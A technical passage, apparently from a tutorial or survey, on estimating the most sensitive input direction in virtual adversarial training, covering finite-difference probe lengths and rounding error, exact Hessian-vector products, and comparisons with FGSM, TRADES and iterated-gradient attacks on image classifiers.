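### The error from a short probe

Floating-point rounding limits how short a useful probe can be. Miyato and colleagues set the probe length ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their 2017 experiments. A unit vector over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical coordinate of 0.018, so the probe changes a typical pixel value by 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The change is less than half that spacing, so a pixel value in this range rounds back to its old value.

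About one coordinate in ten of a Gaussian vector is large enough to avoid this, and the pixel then moves by a full 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. In an image of only such bright pixels, the applied probe would change about 300 of them and have a cosine of about 0.65 with the intended d. Darker pixels keep more of the probe, because floating-point numbers are denser near zero. This distortion does little harm on the first step, since d was random and a different random vector works about as well.

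Rounding at the output is more serious. Suppose all nine non-zero eigenvalues of a ten-class model equal 2.25. The curvature along a random unit vector then averages 2.25 × 9/3072 = 0.0066. Curvature is the variance of the logits' rates of change, so those rates typically differ by about 0.08, and a probe of 10⁻⁶ shifts the logits relative to one another by about 8 × 10⁻⁸. In single precision, adjacent representable values between 1 and 2 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. For logits in that range, the computed q − p is therefore mostly rounding error, even before counting errors that build up across layers.

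The backward pass may explain why training still worked at this probe length. If an error vector takes the place of q − p, the backward pass still multiplies it by Jᵀ. The result is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class logits and, like Hd, has almost no component in the flat directions. The multiplication also enlarges the components to which the logits respond strongly. The backward pass itself stays accurate because floating-point arithmetic loses digits when it subtracts nearly equal numbers, but not when it multiplies small ones.

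Pure rounding error therefore has roughly the effect of half a step of power iteration. In the small model, a perturbation with equal components along both inputs has 61% of the maximum curvature, and one exact multiplication by H raises this to 96%. Replacing q − p with an error vector that has equal components along the two columns of J, scaled to unit length, gives 81%. Good training results with ξ = 10⁻⁶ are therefore weak evidence that the estimates of Hd are accurate.

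The estimate fails if q and p round to the same numbers. This happens easily in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Representable probabilities are about 0.002 apart just below 0.5 and 0.004 apart just above. Rounding the small model's probabilities to bfloat16 turns the estimate at ξ = 0.01 into (1.17, 0.39), which is still usable. At ξ = 0.001, all three probabilities round back to their original values, so q − p and the gradient are zero, and the gradient gives no direction. Computing the softmax in 32 bits doesn't help if the logits come from a bfloat16 layer, because representable logits between 4 and 8 are 0.03 apart.

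The total error at probe length ξ is roughly aξ + b/ξ, where a measures how strongly the gradient bends and b is the rounding error in the gradient. It is smallest at ξ = √(b/a). For the small model in 32-bit arithmetic, a is about 0.43 and b about 10⁻⁷, so the best probe length is near 5 × 10⁻⁴. The ten-class model's logits change about 18 times more slowly along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions than along a sensitive one, so the probe must be about 18 times longer, near 0.01, to produce the same change in output. In 64-bit arithmetic, b is smaller by a factor of several hundred million, so a probe length of 10⁻⁶ works well.

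These figures are rough and depend on the units of the input. Pixels that run from 0 to 255 need a probe 255 times longer than pixels that run from 0 to 1. The instructions for *vat tf*, the TensorFlow code that Miyato and colleagues released, list a library for whitening, which removes correlations between pixels and evens out their variances. Their CIFAR-10 commands set ε to 8 or 10, around ten million times the probe length in the paper.

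### Probe lengths in published code

Many implementations keep the value from the paper. Mohammadi's *Add virtual adversarial training loss* adapts the TensorFlow code and sets ξ to 10⁻⁶. CleverHans, a library of adversarial attacks, has the same default and works in 32 bits, as does TensorFlow's *nsl.configs.VirtualAdvConfig*. PyTorch Adapt's *vat loss* also uses 10⁻⁶. Other PyTorch versions use far longer probes, with a default ξ of 1 in Shadow, a library for semi-supervised learning, and 10 in *adv.py*, a widely copied form of the loss.

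The difference of seven orders of magnitude probably comes from how the programs rescale the gradient. The code in *adv.py* differentiates with respect to the unit vector d instead of the shifted input x + ξd. By the chain rule, this multiplies the gradient by another factor of ξ, so its length is about ξ²‖Hd‖. Averaging the divergence over a batch of 100 examples divides each example's gradient by 100. With ξ = 10⁻⁶ and ‖Hd‖ = 1, the gradient for one example has length about 10⁻¹⁴.

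To avoid dividing by zero, *adv.py* adds 10⁻⁸ to the vector's length before dividing by it. With ξ = 10⁻⁶, the "unit" vector would then have length 10⁻¹⁴/(10⁻¹⁴ + 10⁻⁸), or about a millionth, and the penalty would train the model against almost no perturbation. With ξ = 0.01, the vector would have 99% of the intended length, but only 1% for a confident prediction with ‖Hd‖ = 10⁻⁴. That is a reason to choose a longer probe, but ξ = 1 is already enough to restore 99% in that case. The added 10⁻⁸ therefore explains why ξ = 10⁻⁶ fails in this code, but it doesn't justify a probe ten times as long as the code's default radius of 1.

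The problem can be fixed by changing how the gradient is normalised. Mohammadi's code differentiates with respect to the vector of length ξ, which avoids the extra factor. It then divides the gradient by its largest entry plus 10⁻¹², which brings the entries up to ordinary size, before dividing by the length. The package dfa_recommender, which has no default for ξ, differentiates with respect to the shifted input and adds only 10⁻¹⁶ to the length. Using a general-purpose normalisation function can reintroduce the problem. For example, the one in Chainer, an older deep-learning framework, adds 10⁻⁵ to the length by default, which would scale a gradient of length 10⁻⁶ to only about 9% of unit length.

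Shadow's documentation likewise recommends a ξ small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough that the perturbation doesn't collapse. An optional check warns the user when the perturbation is shorter than a tenth of ε. Logging the perturbation's length would catch this failure in any implementation.

Shadow sets ξ and ε to 1 by default, so it computes the gradient at a random point at the full radius. This gives a step of gradient ascent on D rather than an estimate of Hd. The step may find a larger divergence when D is far from quadratic at that distance, but it doesn't measure u. D is also no longer symmetric at that distance. In the small model, a step of length 1 along (0.6, 0.8) gives D = 0.407, and the opposite step gives 0.614. By default, Shadow computes D for both signs of the finished perturbation and keeps the one with the larger D, which requires no label.

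### Exact products

Automatic differentiation can produce Hd with no probe length to choose. Pearlmutter published the general method in 1994. It treats Hd as the derivative of ∇D(td) with respect to the number t, at t = 0, and differentiates the gradient calculation itself. In a framework that can differentiate a gradient, the steps are:

1. Compute ∇D(r) at r = 0 and keep the record of the calculation.
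2. Take the inner product of ∇D(r) with d, treating d as constant, to get a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to r.

Because H is symmetric, differentiating dᵀ∇D(r) with respect to r at r = 0 gives Hd. The gradient ∇D(r) is zero at that point, but its derivative is not. Miyato and colleagues mentioned Pearlmutter's method in 2015 but didn't use it because it was awkward to implement in the Caffe and Chainer frameworks. JAX and PyTorch now support it directly, so that reason mostly no longer applies.

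A second exact method uses the factorisation H = JᵀFJ and needs only first derivatives. A forward-mode product computes Jd, the rates of change of the logits along d, by propagating derivatives through the network together with the ordinary values. Subtracting the mean of these rates under p from each rate, then multiplying each result by the corresponding probability, applies F without building the matrix. An ordinary backward pass then applies Jᵀ.

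In the small model, Jd = (1.2, 0.2, −1.4). Its mean under p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is 0.3, so the deviations are (0.9, −0.1, −1.7). Weighting them by the probabilities gives (0.45, −0.025, −0.425). The backward product is (2 × 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.425, −0.025 + 0.425) = (1.35, 0.40), which is the exact answer.

This method suits low-precision arithmetic much better than finite differences do. It never subtracts two almost identical sets of probabilities, and storing a rate in bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%, regardless of step size. It can still lose precision when all the logits rise together, because the mean rate is then much larger than the deviations from it. The method also requires knowing F. For an output other than a softmax, or a divergence whose second derivatives nobody has worked out, Pearlmutter's method is simpler because it needs only a program that computes D.

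JAX and current versions of PyTorch have functions for both forward-mode and reverse-mode products. If an operation in the network has no forward-mode rule, two reverse-mode derivatives give the same result. The first computes Jᵀw for a vector w. For a fixed d, dᵀJᵀw is linear in w, so the second derivative, taken with respect to w, gives Jd. Hand-written fast routines, such as some for the attention layers of language models, may support only a single reverse derivative. The alternatives are then a slower standard routine or finite differences, which are the most portable method.

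The power-iteration function in Optax, an optimisation library for JAX, accepts either a matrix or a function that multiplies a vector by the matrix, so a user can pass in either exact product. With a function, the user must also supply the starting vector. Optax can stop early once the relative error of its eigenvalue estimate falls below a chosen tolerance. This criterion makes more sense with an exact product, because finite differences add truncation and rounding errors to the estimate that further steps don't remove.

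### Solving the problem outright for few classes

With few classes, one can skip both the random start and the iteration by using the C × C matrix AᵀA from the first section. Its entry in row j and column k is √(p_j p_k) g_jᵀg_k, where g_j and g_k are label gradients. For the small model the matrix is

[1.125, −0.795, −0.795]
[−0.795, 0.8125, 0.3125]
[−0.795, 0.3125, 0.8125]

and its top eigenvector is w = (0.707, −0.5, −0.5), with eigenvalue 2.25. The vector Aw is the sum of √p_k w_k g_k over the classes, which here is (−1.5, 0). Its length is 1.5 = √λ₁, and scaling it to unit length gives (−1, 0), which is u with the sign reversed.

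The other eigenvectors of the small matrix give the remaining sensitive directions in the same way, so this one calculation also replaces deflation. With ten classes, it works well for studying individual inputs or checking a faster estimate. Two classes need only one backward pass to compute the gradient of z₁ − z₂, while for a thousand classes the product methods are the practical choice.

The number of classes matters less when the perturbation applies to the last hidden state of a language model. There J is the final layer's weight matrix W, which is already in memory, so computing Hd only requires multiplying d by W, then F, then Wᵀ, with no pass through the rest of the network. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, H has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes at four bytes each. That is small enough to build H explicitly and find all its eigenvectors with a standard routine.

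## Gradient-sign perturbations and how they differ

Power iteration has to start from a random probe because the gradient of the output divergence is zero at r = 0. The loss for a known label has a nonzero gradient there, which a single backward pass computes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which builds a perturbation directly from this label gradient by adding ε to each input value where the gradient is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative.

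To derive it, write g for the label gradient. A small perturbation r changes the loss by about

gᵀr = g₁r₁ + … + g_I r_I.

Suppose each entry of r is at most ε in absolute value. Each term g_i r_i is then at most ε|g_i|, with equality when r_i = ε sign(g_i). The entries can be chosen independently, so all the terms can reach their maxima together. The perturbation that most increases the linearised loss is therefore r = ε sign(g), which raises it by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_I|).

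The limit on each entry reflects how computers store images. An image with 8 bits per pixel doesn't record brightness differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't respond to them. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that such differences can still add up. If a unit has n weights of average magnitude m, a step aligned with their signs shifts its value by εmn, whereas changes of ±ε with random signs mostly cancel. With Gaussian weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the aligned shift is about 22 times the typical random one. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

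A limit on the Euclidean length of r gives a different maximiser, because a larger change to one entry leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀr is at most ‖g‖‖r‖, with equality when r points along g. The maximiser is therefore the rescaled gradient r = εg/‖g‖, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive both this step and the gradient-sign step from Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms. Hölder's inequality also covers a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, where the best step changes only the input value whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value.

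Unlike the perturbation εu, FGSM needs a label. It also uses a linear approximation of the loss instead of a quadratic approximation of the divergence, and it limits the perturbation by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length.

### The label and the linear term

An exact formula separates the effect of the label from that of the curvature. Let δ be the change in the logits that r causes. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy loss for label k gives the change in that loss:

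(Σ_j p_jδ_j − δ_k) + D(r).

The bracket depends on the label, and for a short step it is approximately g_kᵀr, where g_k is the gradient for label k. The divergence D(r) is the same for every label. In the small model, with the second class as the label and r = (0.1, −0.1), the bracket is 0.25 and D is 0.0133, so the loss rises by their sum, 0.263. Gradient methods maximise the linear part of the bracket and ignore D, while power iteration searches for the r that makes D large.

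Halving the step halves the linear part but divides D by about four, so the linear part dominates the change in loss for short steps. Reversing the step turns 0.25 into −0.25 and barely changes D. The label gradient therefore has a definite sign, unlike u. It is also the better choice for making the model wrong about a given label. At Euclidean length 0.1, a step along the gradient for the second class raises that class's loss by 0.189, compared with 0.161 for a step along u.

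The linear approximation can also fail at the step sizes common in training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models can suddenly lose robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step adversarial training.

The curvature along a label's gradient depends on the label. In the small model, the gradient for the first class is (−1.5, 0), which lies along u, the direction of maximum curvature. The curvature along the gradients for the other two classes, (1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1), is 76% of the maximum. If the second input affected the logits three times as strongly, u would be (0, 1), and the curvature would be 50% of the maximum along the first class's gradient and 90% along the other two.

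Both kinds of method end with a backward pass, which turns a vector c, with one number per class, into the input direction Jᵀc. For a label gradient, c is p − e_k, which depends only on the label and the current probabilities. One power step instead uses c = FJd, where d is the random start. A single pass would return u exactly if c were FJu, but computing FJu requires already knowing u. Similarly, Roth and colleagues point out that one gradient is generally a poor substitute for the dominant singular vector of J, because the loss function determines c regardless of which c the network amplifies most.

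### Why the norm matters

For the small model, with the second class as the label, the results depend heavily on how we measure a perturbation's size. The table gives the quadratic approximation to the divergence, ½rᵀHr, first for steps of Euclidean length 0.1 and then for steps whose largest entry is 0.1.

| Direction | Share of λ₁ | Divergence at length 0.1 | Divergence at largest entry 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
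| Dominant direction (1, 0) | 100% | 0.01125 | 0.01125 |
| Label gradient (1.5, −1) | 76% | 0.00856 | 0.01236 |
| Sign vector (1, −1) | 61% | 0.00688 | 0.01375 |

At equal Euclidean length, the dominant direction has the largest divergence. Under a limit of 0.1 per entry, the sign perturbation (0.1, −0.1) has a larger divergence than the dominant direction, because its greater Euclidean length, 0.141, outweighs the lower curvature along it. No perturbation within this limit has a quadratic divergence above 0.01375. The most sensitive direction therefore depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation.

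The difference grows with the number of inputs. A perturbation that changes all I entries by ε has Euclidean length ε√I, which is about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image. Shrinking u until its largest entry is ε changes most pixels by far less than the limit permits. If the 3,072 entries of u look like Gaussian numbers, the largest is about 3.7 times the typical size, and using ε sign(u) instead gives at least eight times the quadratic divergence. Under a per-pixel limit, taking the signs of u is therefore better than rescaling it, although the result need not be the best perturbation within that limit.

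Finding the best perturbation under a per-entry limit is much harder than finding u. The quadratic form rᵀHr always has a maximum at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, where every entry is ε or −ε, but the box has 2^I corners. Roth and colleagues list the general version of this problem, with a per-entry limit on the input and Euclidean length at the output, as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The Euclidean limit is convenient partly because the best perturbation under it is an eigenvector.

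Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. Li and colleagues trained an MNIST network against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 4. It kept 97.0% accuracy under an iterated-gradient attack with that limit, but only 0.4% under one that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The second attack allowed larger perturbations, however, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10.

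### Where the methods agree

With only two classes, the gradients for both labels lie along the same line. They are −p₂w for the first label and p₁w for the second, where w is again the gradient of z₁ − z₂. Rescaling them to unit length gives −u and u, where u = w/‖w‖.

The only remaining difference between FGSM and the dominant direction is the norm that limits the perturbation. Since rᵀHr = p₁p₂(wᵀr)², the quadratic divergence is largest at r = ε sign(w) when each entry of r is limited to ε, and at r = εw/‖w‖ when the Euclidean length of r is limited to ε. At equal Euclidean length, the curvature along the sign vector is about 64% of the maximum if the entries of w are roughly Gaussian. It is much lower if a few large entries dominate, because the sign function gives tiny entries the same weight as large ones.

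Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the logits are linear in the input. Up to a choice of sign, the FGSM perturbation also maximizes the divergence D at any step size, because D depends on r only through wᵀr and grows as wᵀr moves away from zero in either direction. Once the step is large, the two signs give different divergences. The step that lowers the probability of the more likely class gives the larger one, and it follows that class's label gradient.

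The agreement nearly holds for a model with many classes if two of them share almost all the probability and the label is one of the two. It can fail if an image is mislabelled as a third class to which the model assigns very low probability. The gradient then depends strongly on that class's logit, which has almost no influence on H, so the gradient may point far from u.

### The model's own prediction as the label

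When no label is available and the model's own output probabilities are used as the target, the cross-entropy loss equals D plus the entropy of the original output. That entropy doesn't depend on r, so the loss, like D, has zero gradient at r = 0, and a gradient-based attack that starts there can't move.

Using the most probable class as a hard label restores a non-zero gradient, but it discards most of the information in a confident prediction. With p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) in the small model, the gradient for the first class is only (−0.06, 0). That class contributes about 2% of λ₁, and the two improbable classes contribute the rest because their gradients are much longer. Rescaling the short gradient gives the right direction in this model, but it may not in general.

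Drawing one label at random from the model's output distribution avoids a fixed choice of label. Since H is the average of g_k g_kᵀ, the sampled label's gradient has a mean squared component of λ_i along the eigenvector v_i. For one power step from a random start, the mean squared component is proportional to λ_i². In the small model, the mean squared component along u is 4.5 times that along the second eigenvector for the sampled gradient, and about 20 times for the power step. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* uses sampled labels to estimate the power step, by averaging (g_yᵀd)g_y over draws of the label y.

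Miyato and colleagues keep the full output distribution and avoid the zero gradient at the unperturbed input by taking the gradient at the random offset ξd. They note that with one power step the result has the same form as the rescaled label gradient, εg/‖g‖. But their g is the gradient of the divergence at a shifted input, and its direction changes with d.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, face the same zero gradient in TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean inputs against robustness. They penalise the difference between the model's outputs on a clean input and on a perturbed one, and they search for the perturbation that makes this difference largest. Their loss can be the cross-entropy between the two output distributions, so the search has the same gradient as one on D. The search has these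 steps:

1. Add an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.001 to each input value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss between the clean output and the output at the current point.
3. Move every entry by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring any entry that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times.

For CIFAR-10, they set K = 10, ε = 0.031 and the step to 0.007. The random start has a Euclidean length of about 0.055, tens of thousands of times the 10⁻⁶ that Miyato and colleagues use for their offset, so rounding errors are much less of a threat. The first step computes approximately Hr₀, where r₀ is the random start, and moves along the signs of its entries. This is a power step that takes signs instead of dividing by the length.

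TRADES takes each step from the point the previous one reached, whereas virtual adversarial training discards the offset after taking the gradient. Later gradients in TRADES are taken at perturbations almost as large as the limit, which an entry reaches at the fifth step if its gradient keeps the same sign. D may no longer be quadratic at that size, so the search can find changes in the output that H at the original input doesn't predict, but its result isn't an estimate of u.

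The search for a perturbation can also use the true label while the penalty stays unchanged. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that searching with cross-entropy on the true label gave the best robust accuracy when training data were scarce, but searching with the KL divergence did better when data were plentiful.

### When repeated gradient steps become power iteration

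An iterated-gradient attack, often called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a gradient ascent step and projects the perturbation back into the allowed region. Roth and colleagues prove that one form of this attack is the power method. This form starts from a random point within the allowed region and maximises the distance ‖z(x + r) − z(x)‖ between the perturbed and clean logits, without using labels or probabilities.

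The corresponding matrix quantity is an operator norm of J, the largest size of Jv for an input vector v of size one. The input and output sizes can be measured with different norms. If both norms are Euclidean, the operator norm is the spectral norm, and the maximising v is the dominant singular vector of J, which is the top eigenvector of JᵀJ.

Let α be the step size. As α grows without limit, the previous perturbation becomes negligible beside the new step, so projection leaves only r = εv, where v is the latest steepest direction. If the whole region of allowed perturbations lies inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the logits change by exactly εJv. Differentiating the distance then sends a multiple of Jv back through Jᵀ. With Euclidean norms, each round replaces v with JᵀJv scaled to unit length, which is power iteration on JᵀJ. With a per-entry limit on the input, the round ends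 with signs instead:

v ← sign(JᵀJv).

Training against the attack then amounts to penalising the operator norm at each training input. This equivalence depends on several conditions, and relaxing each one has a different effect.

If the perturbation crosses into another linear region, J changes between rounds, so the attack no longer multiplies by one fixed matrix. It may still find a larger change in the output, but the singular vectors of J at x no longer determine the result. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary inputs and their FGSM perturbations lie in different linear regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random one. The paper presents this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. However, J may change only slightly at each boundary, so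 the extra crossings don't by themselves refute that view. Roth and colleagues found that J stays nearly constant out to the training radius in adversarially trained networks but not in normally trained ones, so treating J as fixed is safer once adversarial training has smoothed the network.

With a finite step, the new perturbation combines the old one with the new direction. In the small model, JᵀJ = diag(6, 2), so each round of the Euclidean attack with unlimited steps multiplies the tangent of the angle to (1, 0) by 1/3. With a step of a quarter of the radius, the factor is about 0.87 once the perturbation has reached the full radius and is close to (1, 0). The attack still converges to the same direction but needs almost eight times as many rounds. The TRADES step on CIFAR-10 is similar, at a little under a quarter of its limit, although its sign steps have no such simple convergence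 rate.

**Particular norms.** The theorem applies when the input limit and the output distance use the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length or the largest absolute value. The steepest step under a general norm raises the gradient's entries to some power, and projecting an unlimited step applies that power again. This second application has no effect for these three norms, but for others it changes the step's direction, so the attack and the power method perform different updates.

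A distance between logits does not depend on the probabilities, so the dominant singular vector of J can differ from u. If the small model's probabilities were (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), H would be diag(0.18, 0.98) and u would be (0, 1). The dominant singular vector would still be (1, 0), which would have only 18% of the maximum curvature because most of the change along the first input would affect the logit of a class with probability 0.02. For short steps, replacing J with F^½J repairs the argument, where F^½ is the symmetric square root of F. Power iteration then uses JᵀFJ = H and finds u. At larger radii, the softmax makes D non-quadratic even where the logits are linear, so the equivalence for the KL divergence is only approximate.

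A label loss also breaks the equivalence, because its gradient at the clean input, g, isn't zero. Inside one linear region, the gradient at r is approximately g + Hr, so g pulls every step in the same direction. In the small model, with the second class as the label and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, g has length 1.80 and Hr has length at most 0.225. Repeated steps therefore stay close to the direction of g instead of turning towards u. The curvature term Hr matters more when g is small, as it can be for a confident, correct prediction, although confidence also shrinks H.

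The theorem equates two algorithms but doesn't guarantee that either finds the maximum, even when all its conditions hold. With Euclidean norms, power iteration from a random start almost always finds it. With signs, the quadratic form never decreases from one corner to the next, but the iteration can stop at the wrong corner. Suppose the two inputs of the small model had a covariance of 0.3, so that both off-diagonal entries of H were 0.3. From r = (0.1, −0.1), the product Hr is (0.195, −0.02). Its signs give the same perturbation again, so the iteration stops there, with a quadratic divergence of 0.01075. The corner (0.1, 0.1) has a higher divergence of 0.01675. More steps wouldn't help, but another random start might.

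## How accurate each estimate is

Someone who wants to interpret the most sensitive direction needs a vector close to u, while a training method only needs a perturbation that changes the output a lot. Four measures of accuracy cover these uses:

- the cosine of the angle between the estimate d and u, ignoring its sign;
- the share of λ₁ that the curvature along d reaches, dᵀHd/λ₁;
- the output divergence D(εd) at the radius in use, compared with the largest divergence at that radius;
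- the benefit to a model trained with the estimate, such as a lower test error.

The two measures can disagree, because an estimate d can have nearly the maximum curvature and still point well away from u. Suppose λ₁ = 1.00 and λ₂ = 0.98, and d lies halfway between the two corresponding eigenvectors. Its cosine with u is only 0.71, an angle of 45°, but the curvature along it is 0.99, or 99% of the maximum. A cosine near 1, however, guarantees curvature near the maximum. H has no negative eigenvalues, so the curvature along d, as a share of λ₁, is never below the squared cosine. An estimate with a cosine of 0.9 therefore has at least 81% of the maximum curvature.

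Averaging the share over many inputs can mislead because λ₁ varies between inputs. In the small model, λ₁ is 2.25 at the original probabilities and 0.18 when the model is 98% confident. If an estimate reaches half the maximum at the first input and all of it at the second, the mean share is 75%, but the two perturbations together reach only 54% of the available curvature. The 54% figure is the one that matters for a penalty that sums divergences.

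A larger divergence doesn't always make a better model. When Miyato and colleagues raised ε beyond its best value, the penalty smoothed the output over images that no longer looked natural, and performance fell.

### Tests of the number of steps

In 2017, Miyato and colleagues varied the number of power iterations, K, on MNIST with all labels and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The penalty, the average divergence along the estimated direction at the training radius, rose sharply from K = 0 to K = 1 and then levelled off. Test error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed beyond K = 1.

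| Steps K | Test error | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.18% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 14.19% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 14.25% | 0.18 |

Results varied enough between runs that the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, but a large gain is unlikely. For comparison, replacing random directions with one-step estimates lowered the error by 3.7 points on a smaller network.

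The results don't establish their conclusion that λ₁/λ₂ must have been very large, though they rightly warn that this isn't guaranteed for other data and models. With ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues are non-zero, and most of the jump at K = 1 comes from removing the perturbation's components in the thousands of directions with zero eigenvalues.

The opposite extreme, in which all nine nonzero eigenvalues are equal, produces the same curve. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions would average 0.3% of the maximum curvature, and one step would raise that to 100%.

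The plateau is evidence against a moderate gap between λ₁ and the other eigenvalues. If the other eight were half of λ₁, a starting vector with equal components would reach 67% of the maximum after one step and 98.5% after four. At a small radius, the penalty would rise by nearly half between K = 1 and K = 4. The results therefore fit either one eigenvalue far above the rest or several close together at the top.

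Training may well make the second case more likely. The penalty reduces the largest eigenvalue at each input but does little to reduce the smaller ones, so the gap between them should narrow. Checking this would require measuring the eigenvalues during training.

The earlier evidence for K = 1 is weaker because it comes only from data with two classes. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found that K made little difference to the test error on two synthetic data sets, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. With two classes, the first step already gives u, apart from finite-difference error, so further steps could not improve the estimate.

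Both tests are also limited because all K steps use the curvature at x. Even if the results plateau as K increases, a search further from x could find a larger divergence at radius ε.

### Alignment with the dominant singular vector

Roth and colleagues, however, argue that neither one label gradient nor one power step generally approximates the dominant singular vector of J well enough. In their view, this explains why training against single-step attacks doesn't protect a network from iterated ones.

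They measured alignment on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. For 2,000 test images, they ran an iterated-gradient attack with ten steps and a limit on Euclidean length, and computed the cosine between the finished perturbation and the dominant singular vector. They compared four ways of training the network:

- ordinary training;
- adversarial training;
- a penalty on the spectral norm of J at each training input;
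- a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which doesn't depend on the data.

The networks trained with adversarial training and with the penalty on J had similar cosines, which were higher than those of the other two networks. The cosine fell for all four networks as the radius grew. Roth and colleagues expected this, because the linear approximation of a network becomes less accurate as the perturbation gets longer.

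These cosines are for ten-step attacks, so they don't show how close a single step comes. Roth and colleagues argue against a single step because the loss function determines which combination of logits the gradient follows. That argument applies to a label gradient, but the combination a power step follows also depends on J.

In a related measurement, they compared the perturbations with all the singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, instead of the logits' Jacobian. The perturbations aligned most strongly with the vectors that had the largest singular values. A hidden layer usually has more units than there are classes, so its Jacobian can have many more sensitive directions than H, and a single power step has more directions to separate.

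The two groups' claims can both be true of the same network. Roth and colleagues are concerned with closeness to the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, which ignores the output probabilities, while Miyato and colleagues measured the penalty and the test error for perturbations based on H. For example, with nine non-zero eigenvalues, eight of them equal to 0.9 λ₁, one step from a start with equal components along the eigenvectors gives a direction whose cosine with u is only 0.37 but whose curvature is 91% of the maximum.

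The two groups also want different benefits from training. When Miyato and colleagues tested K, they measured accuracy on unperturbed images when labels are scarce, while Roth and colleagues want robustness to a strong attack. One step could be enough to improve that accuracy but not to provide that robustness.

Even so, a low cosine alone would not explain poor robustness. If the top eigenvalues are nearly tied, a one-step perturbation is almost as strong as εu for short steps, and different random starts cover the top directions over many updates. Poor robustness is more likely to come from changes in J within the radius. Roth and colleagues found that the largest singular value of a normally trained network grows as the input moves away from a data point. A direction computed at x can therefore miss the most sensitive directions nearby, no matter how many power steps are used. An iterated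 attack can find them because it recomputes its gradient at each new point.

### Steps of finite size

The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of ½ε²λ₁ along u. In the small model the logits are exactly linear in the input, so any error comes from the softmax. The table compares the prediction with the true divergence along u, the divergence along the reversed label gradient for the second class, and the largest divergence in any direction.

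| Radius | Predicted along u | True D along u | D along reversed label gradient | Largest D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01125 | 0.01121 | 0.00865 | 0.01121 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.855 | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 4.500 | 2.309 | 2.327 | 2.350 |
| 3 | 10.125 | 3.807 | 4.057 | 4.061 |

The prediction is nearly exact at a radius of 0.1 but 32% too high at r = (1, 0). The error keeps growing at larger radii because D increases only in proportion to the radius once the softmax saturates.

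The direction is more accurate than the predicted size. Up to a radius of about 1.5, no direction gives a larger divergence than u. Beyond that, the best perturbation lies at an angle to the line through u, 24° at radius 2 and 31° at radius 3, because a long step increases the divergence more by making one improbable class dominant. The reversed label gradient, which lowers the second class's loss fastest, then gives a larger divergence than u even though it has only 76% of the curvature. Ranking directions by their share of λ₁ can therefore give the wrong order at a large radius. Using u instead of the best perturbation makes little difference in this model, since u still gives 94% of the largest divergence at radius 3.

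For confident predictions, the quadratic formula can instead underestimate the divergence. With p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it predicts a divergence of 0.088 for a step of length 1 along −u, but the true value is 0.263 because the step leaves the region where the softmax is saturated. A well-trained network makes many confident predictions, so λ₁ can badly understate its sensitivity to larger perturbations.

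In a real network, J also changes between the original input and the perturbed one. Adversarial training reduces this change, as Roth and colleagues found, but it doesn't remove the error the softmax causes.

These errors matter because the best training radii are often large. For CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues say that images perturbed at the best radius are "on the verge of total corruption". They apply the formula ½ε²λ₁ only to small ε. The low test error at the radii they used is evidence that the perturbations helped training, but not that they were close to the worst possible.

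### Choosing between u and −u

The random start of power iteration determines whether it returns u or −u. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) points out that the sign matters once the step has a finite size.

Suppose a two-class model gives the more likely class a probability of 0.9. Moving the logit difference by one towards the decision boundary, where the classes are equally likely, lowers this probability to 0.77 and gives a divergence of 0.059. Moving it by one the other way raises the probability to 0.96 and gives a divergence of 0.035. The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.045 in both cases.

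The difference comes from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion. If p is the probability of the more likely class and s is the size of the change in the logit difference, then

D(towards) − D(away) ≈ ⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1)s³.

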